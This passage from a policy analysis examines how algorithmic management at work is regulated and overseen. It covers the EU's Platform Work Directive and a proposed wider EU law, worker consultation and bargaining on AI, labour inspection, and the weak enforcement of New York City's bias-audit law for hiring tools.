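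All this makes consistent rules across borders less likely. A country that adopts AI-specific law today cannot assume that its trading partners will do the same, and it has to justify the cost on domestic grounds.

### Whether algorithmic management needs its own law

The EU already has a law on algorithmic management, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, but it only protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Platforms must tell these workers about automated monitoring and decisions, provide human review, and assess risks to their health and safety. A human must make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

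A warehouse worker whose shifts and targets come from similar software does not get these protections. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law that would cover every worker in the EU. It adopted the resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

The proposed law would apply to automated monitoring and decision systems whether or not they use AI. Employers would have to describe these systems in writing and tell applicants about them when they apply. Workers could demand an explanation and a review of decisions on matters such as pay, tasks and discipline. A human would have to decide whether to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract or change someone's pay. Employers could not process data on workers' emotions, private messages or off-duty activities,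 or try to predict who will join a union.

Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues at Oxford had set out eight similar options in a 2023 blueprint, which usefully distinguished when people should be involved. Workers' representatives can have a say before an employer introduces a system, a manager can take the most serious decisions while it runs, and someone can review its decisions afterwards. Impact assessments keep the whole system under human control. Having a manager approve the software's decisions is only one of these forms of involvement.

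How many people would benefit is uncertain. The European Parliament's research service estimated that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and expected the share to reach 55.5%. The resolution cites a 2024 survey in which 26.5% of workers had their performance monitored by a computer program and 27.4% received tasks from a computer system. Its estimates for companies range from a quarter to 80%. The figures probably differ mainly because the definitions do. The higher ones probably include a lot of ordinary scheduling software, so they are better evidence that a law would reach many workplaces than that many workers need protection.

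The OECD's 2025 survey of employers, by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, is more informative about harm. Although 60% of managers said that algorithmic management improved their own decisions, nearly two-thirds had some concern about the tools they used. 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did not protect workers' health adequately. These concerns weaken the case for relying on human oversight alone, because a manager who can't follow a recommendation is badly placed to correct it.

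BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, and Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, oppose a separate law because they say it would overlap with existing rules and add to costs. It would overlap for high-risk AI, where the AI Act already provides for notice, explanation and human oversight. An employer might have to give a worker two slightly different explanations of the same decision. Members of the Parliament took the objection seriously and asked for an impact assessment before any proposal, including an assessment of the effects on competitiveness and small firms.

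But the objection does not apply to the whole request. The AI Act does not cover simple software that isn't AI, require that a human decide dismissals, or give workers a right to have a decision reviewed. The doctoral researcher Zahra Yusifli sees a deeper problem in the Act's design, which she says resembles a product-safety law and so does too little about the unequal power of employers and workers. An employer can use an accurate, secure and well-documented tool to set an exhausting pace of work. Yusifli therefore recommends additional rules specific to work.

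A short law extending the Platform Work Directive's main protections to other workers would answer much of this criticism with less duplication than a new set of notices and explanations. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the possible topics.

Employers can reasonably ask to see how the AI Act works before new rules are added, since nobody can yet measure what gaps it will leave. But the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, and because older tools are exempt until their developers redesign them, it may take several more years to find out how well the Act protects most workers.

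## Who makes the rules work: worker consultation, bargaining and enforcement

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, employers will have to inform workers' representatives before they use a high-risk system. This will achieve little in a workplace that has no representatives, or where the representatives cannot judge what the employer tells them. Broecke expects social dialogue to play a large part in making the rules work inside firms, and the OECD also wants public inspectors to be better equipped to step in when employers ignore the rules.

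### Whether consultation helps

Although a statute can require an employer to explain a system, it cannot settle how fast the software should make people work in a particular warehouse. Workers can discuss this with their managers, and raise it again when the software changes. Broecke thinks consultation benefits firms too. In the Capgemini Research Institute essay, he reports that workers were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to say AI had improved their performance if their company consulted its workers. The gap for training was similar, with 90% of workers trained in AI saying it had improved their performance, compared with 70% of those without training. He also quotes a manager at an American manufacturer who involves everyone early in a project because "things go better that way".

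Lane and colleagues are right to say only that consultation and training are "associated with" better outcomes. Firms that consult their staff may simply have better managers, who would also choose better software and introduce it more gradually. This is more plausible because the OECD survey asked employers whether they consulted staff about new technologies in general, not about the AI they had adopted. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023), chapter 7 of the *Employment Outlook*, adds that people may think better of AI because someone asked their opinion, even if little about their work has changed.

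The training figures have a similar weakness, since firms may train their keenest staff or spend more on training for tools that work well. But it is much easier to see why training would help, because someone who has learned to use a program will usually get more out of it.

Cazes looked for firmer evidence in a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries. She compared workplaces that used AI with those that did not, and checked whether the difference was larger where workers had representatives. AI use was associated with less heavy lifting, and this difference was 3 percentage points larger in workplaces with a works council (a body that staff elect to represent them inside a firm) and 4 points larger in those with a health and safety representative or committee. She found similar patterns for noise and long hours, though not for every kind of representation.

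Unlike comparing opinions, this method cancels out any benefit that firms with representatives enjoy whether or not they use AI. But Cazes had to count any workplace as using AI if it had robots working alongside people, wearable devices, or software that monitored staff or set their pace, and much of that technology may not be AI. She also could not control for how technologically advanced each workplace was. In firms that used software to monitor performance, representation was associated with one worse outcome, more repetitive arm movements. She treats the findings as a reason for further research, not as proof that representatives improve conditions.

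In 2023 Cazes found no statistical research on how social dialogue affects the adoption of AI, so she turned to studies of robots and other automation. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found that German firms with works councils adopted less automation, but they also found signs that councils encouraged it where many employees did physically demanding work, which suggests that the councils were selective. Belloc, Burdin and Landini found the opposite overall pattern across Europe, where workplaces with employee representatives used more robots and data analytics. Dauth and colleagues found that early robot adoption in German manufacturing led to retraining and no rise in unemployment, unlike in the United States. They suspected that Germany's strong labour institutions were the reason, but had no direct evidence.

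The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026, but its first brief from them, *The employment impact of AI*, is about employment, hiring and job security. The case for consultation therefore still rests mainly on correlations from 2019 and 2022. In slides from September 2025 the OECD nevertheless told governments that outcomes are better when employers consult workers. The evidence is good enough to justify asking employers to talk to their staff, which is a small burden, but not to promise them higher productivity if they do.

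### Why many workers have nobody to speak for them

The share of employees who belong to a trade union fell from 33% to 16% on average across OECD countries between 1985 and 2019. The share covered by a collective agreement fell from 46% to 32%. People in flexible work, including gig work, are 50% less likely to be union members than standard employees, and Cazes points out that platform companies tend to adopt AI early. Unions are therefore weakest in some of the workplaces where software manages people most closely. Employers' organisations have held up better, but they too have few members among small firms and new kinds of business.

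Where unions and works councils exist, they often know little about AI. In 2022 the OECD sent a questionnaire to national confederations, and 14 on the union side and six on the employer side replied. They reported a lack of expertise and of the money to acquire it. Since most replies came from organisations already active on AI, the typical union probably knows even less. Even in Germany, where workers have unusually strong rights to workplace representation, almost two-thirds of works councils and similar bodies in a 2019 survey by the union ver.di had no part in planning or introducing AI, and a third did not know whether their employer used it.

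Employers also know more about their systems than workers do. A firm can add AI through an update to existing software, so nobody treats it as a new technology that requires consultation. Sometimes the employer cannot answer workers' questions because the developer will not disclose how the product works. The British Trades Union Congress fears that employers could use AI against unions, for instance by searching staff emails for union-related words.

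Two countries have passed laws to reduce this imbalance. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works committees the parameters and rules behind algorithms that may affect working conditions. Germany gave works councils the right to consult an outside expert when an employer is considering AI. The two measures would work best together, because councils need both information about an algorithm and the expertise to interpret it. Cazes also recommends training managers and workers' representatives, and helping unions recruit where they have few members. Workers can also collect some evidence themselves with WeClock, an app that lets them record their hours and commutes and share the data with their union.

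### From consultation to bargaining

By 2023 unions and employers had signed only a few agreements that dealt with AI. One of these, a 2021 agreement covering the Spanish banking sector, gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by algorithms, and not to be discriminated against as a result of algorithmic decisions. Banks must also tell workers' representatives what data and systems they use in digital models that run without human intervention. Because the first right covers only decisions made solely by algorithms, a bank can avoid it by having a manager approve the result, much as it can under the GDPR.

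UPS and the Teamsters union took another approach in 2018. They set up a joint committee to review any technological change the company planned, and agreed that affected workers would be retrained instead of dismissed. Their agreement does not depend on the details of any particular system, so it is less likely to go out of date.

Workers can be protected even where few agreements cover AI. The Swedish union Unionen concluded in 2022 that Sweden's existing agreements and laws gave it a good basis for dealing with digital surveillance, though it wanted stronger legal protection of personal integrity.

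Unions welcome the OECD's support for social dialogue but want more than consultation. An employer that consults workers has to listen to them but can then go ahead unchanged. In bargaining, workers can refuse to agree, and the employer has to keep to whatever it signs. In its response to the 2023 *Outlook*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC (2023)) wanted bargaining to have a central role. It pointed to the OECD's case studies, in which interviewees reported higher wages for the workers most affected by AI in only 15% of instances. These tended to be in Austria, where bargaining can be strong. A handful of case studies cannot show that bargaining caused the increases, but they illustrate why unions want more than consultation, which can make a job more enjoyable without giving workers any of the money AI saved.

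TUAC also thought the OECD's surveys made AI look too good. They missed people who had left their firms and mostly reached early adopters, and because the OECD surveyed workers online, they excluded anyone without internet access. TUAC was harsher about the OECD's later advice to companies on responsible AI. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, complains that the guidance goes no further than sharing information and consulting. It gives workers no part in monitoring risks or deciding what to do about them, and does not mention collective bargaining.

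Christy Hoffman (2024), who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, disagrees with Cazes about the main obstacle. She told an OECD meeting in April 2024 that unions have long negotiated over technology and know how to do it. She thinks the problem is that too few workers have collective agreements, especially among those AI is likely to affect. She wants more sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. The ver.di survey suggests that she underrates the lack of knowledge, since a works council can hardly negotiate over software it doesn't know about. But she is right that expertise does not help a union in a firm where it has no members.

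Employers have some good reasons to prefer flexible talks inside the firm. AI systems change after an employer installs them, so an agreement about today's tools may soon be useless. Cazes accepts this, and expects unions and employers to rely less on fixed rules and more on regular consultation. Earlier OECD research also gives direct talks some support, as it found better working conditions where managers spoke directly with staff, with or without formal representatives, but not where there were only representatives. Cazes warns against reading too much into this, because workers may turn to formal representation when managers refuse to talk to them.

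Whether informal consultation is enough depends largely on the subject. In the OECD's questionnaire, employers' organisations worried most about skills, while unions worried most about ethical problems. A firm and its workers both gain from good training, so an informal conversation may be enough to arrange it. They are more likely to disagree about how closely the firm may monitor people or who should benefit from higher productivity, and when they do, workers need some way to say no. Agreements like the one at UPS suggest that bargaining can still be flexible if both sides negotiate a procedure and leave the details for later.

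### Inspectors, complaints and rubber stamps

About two-thirds of employees in OECD countries have no collective agreement. Those who also lack other representatives depend on public authorities or on their own willingness to complain. The OECD's 2024 paper, *Using AI in the Workplace*, warns that labour inspectorates may lack the knowledge or capacity to deal with AI. An inspector visiting a factory can easily spot a blocked fire exit, but not the rule an AI system uses to score workers. The OECD recommends strengthening inspectorates and suggests audits and safety certificates for AI systems, which would at least give inspectors documents to check.

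Complaints are a poor substitute for inspection because people may not know when they are using AI. The OECD cites a British survey in which only 17% of adults said they could often or always tell.

Human oversight is hard to inspect too, because a manager who merely approves whatever the software decides, which the OECD calls "rubber-stamping", still signs every dismissal. An inspector would learn more from how long the manager spent on each case and how often she overruled the system. But if she never overruled it, she may have been careless, or the software may have made good decisions. The best test might be to give her some cases with known mistakes and see whether she catches them. The OECD makes a more modest suggestion, that employers should explain what the people who oversee a system are responsible for.

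### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and its experience is the best available test of how such rules work. The city's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers hiring and promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use an automated tool only if they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. Every year, an independent auditor must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

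The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men can keep using it, at least under this law, as long as it publishes the figure. But a rejected applicant could use that figure in court, so an employer with bad results has a strong reason not to publish them.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

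These numbers are very low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two firms can therefore use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should.

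Rubber-stamping does the most damage here. An employer can stay outside the law by saying its recruiters treat the software's ranking as one factor among several. If the recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, a job applicant has no way to find out.

Published audits may understate how many tools fall short of the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below it, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

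Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applications, though not all of it would fall under the law.

They also found serious weaknesses in the audits, including missing data on applicants' sex and race. Suppose an audit shows that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women got through, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 20 of them got through. If these were 20 men, of whom 13 got through, and 20 women, of whom seven did, the totals become 63 of 120 men and 49 of 120 women. The ratio falls to 0.78, below the threshold. For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. This is little help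 in judging an employer that interviews only the top 5%, where the gap between groups may be much larger.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the findings. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

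The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations are the most promising changes, because better complaint routing only helps applicants who already suspect a problem. Employers will still be the first to decide whether the law covers them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, which would make published audits easier to find. It would reveal missing audits only if employers also had to declare which tools they use.

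The city's experience is a good argument against letting firms decide whether a rule applies to them and then relying on complaints to enforce it. It is weaker evidence against bias audits themselves, because so few employers have published one.

The EU's AI Act should leave employers less room to exempt themselves. But since developers of hiring tools will normally assess their own compliance, national authorities will need specialists who can tell when an assessment is wrong. It is unclear how many countries have them, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives governments only about another year to prepare. The officials who handle cases will also have to ask these specialists for help, which officials in New York did not do.
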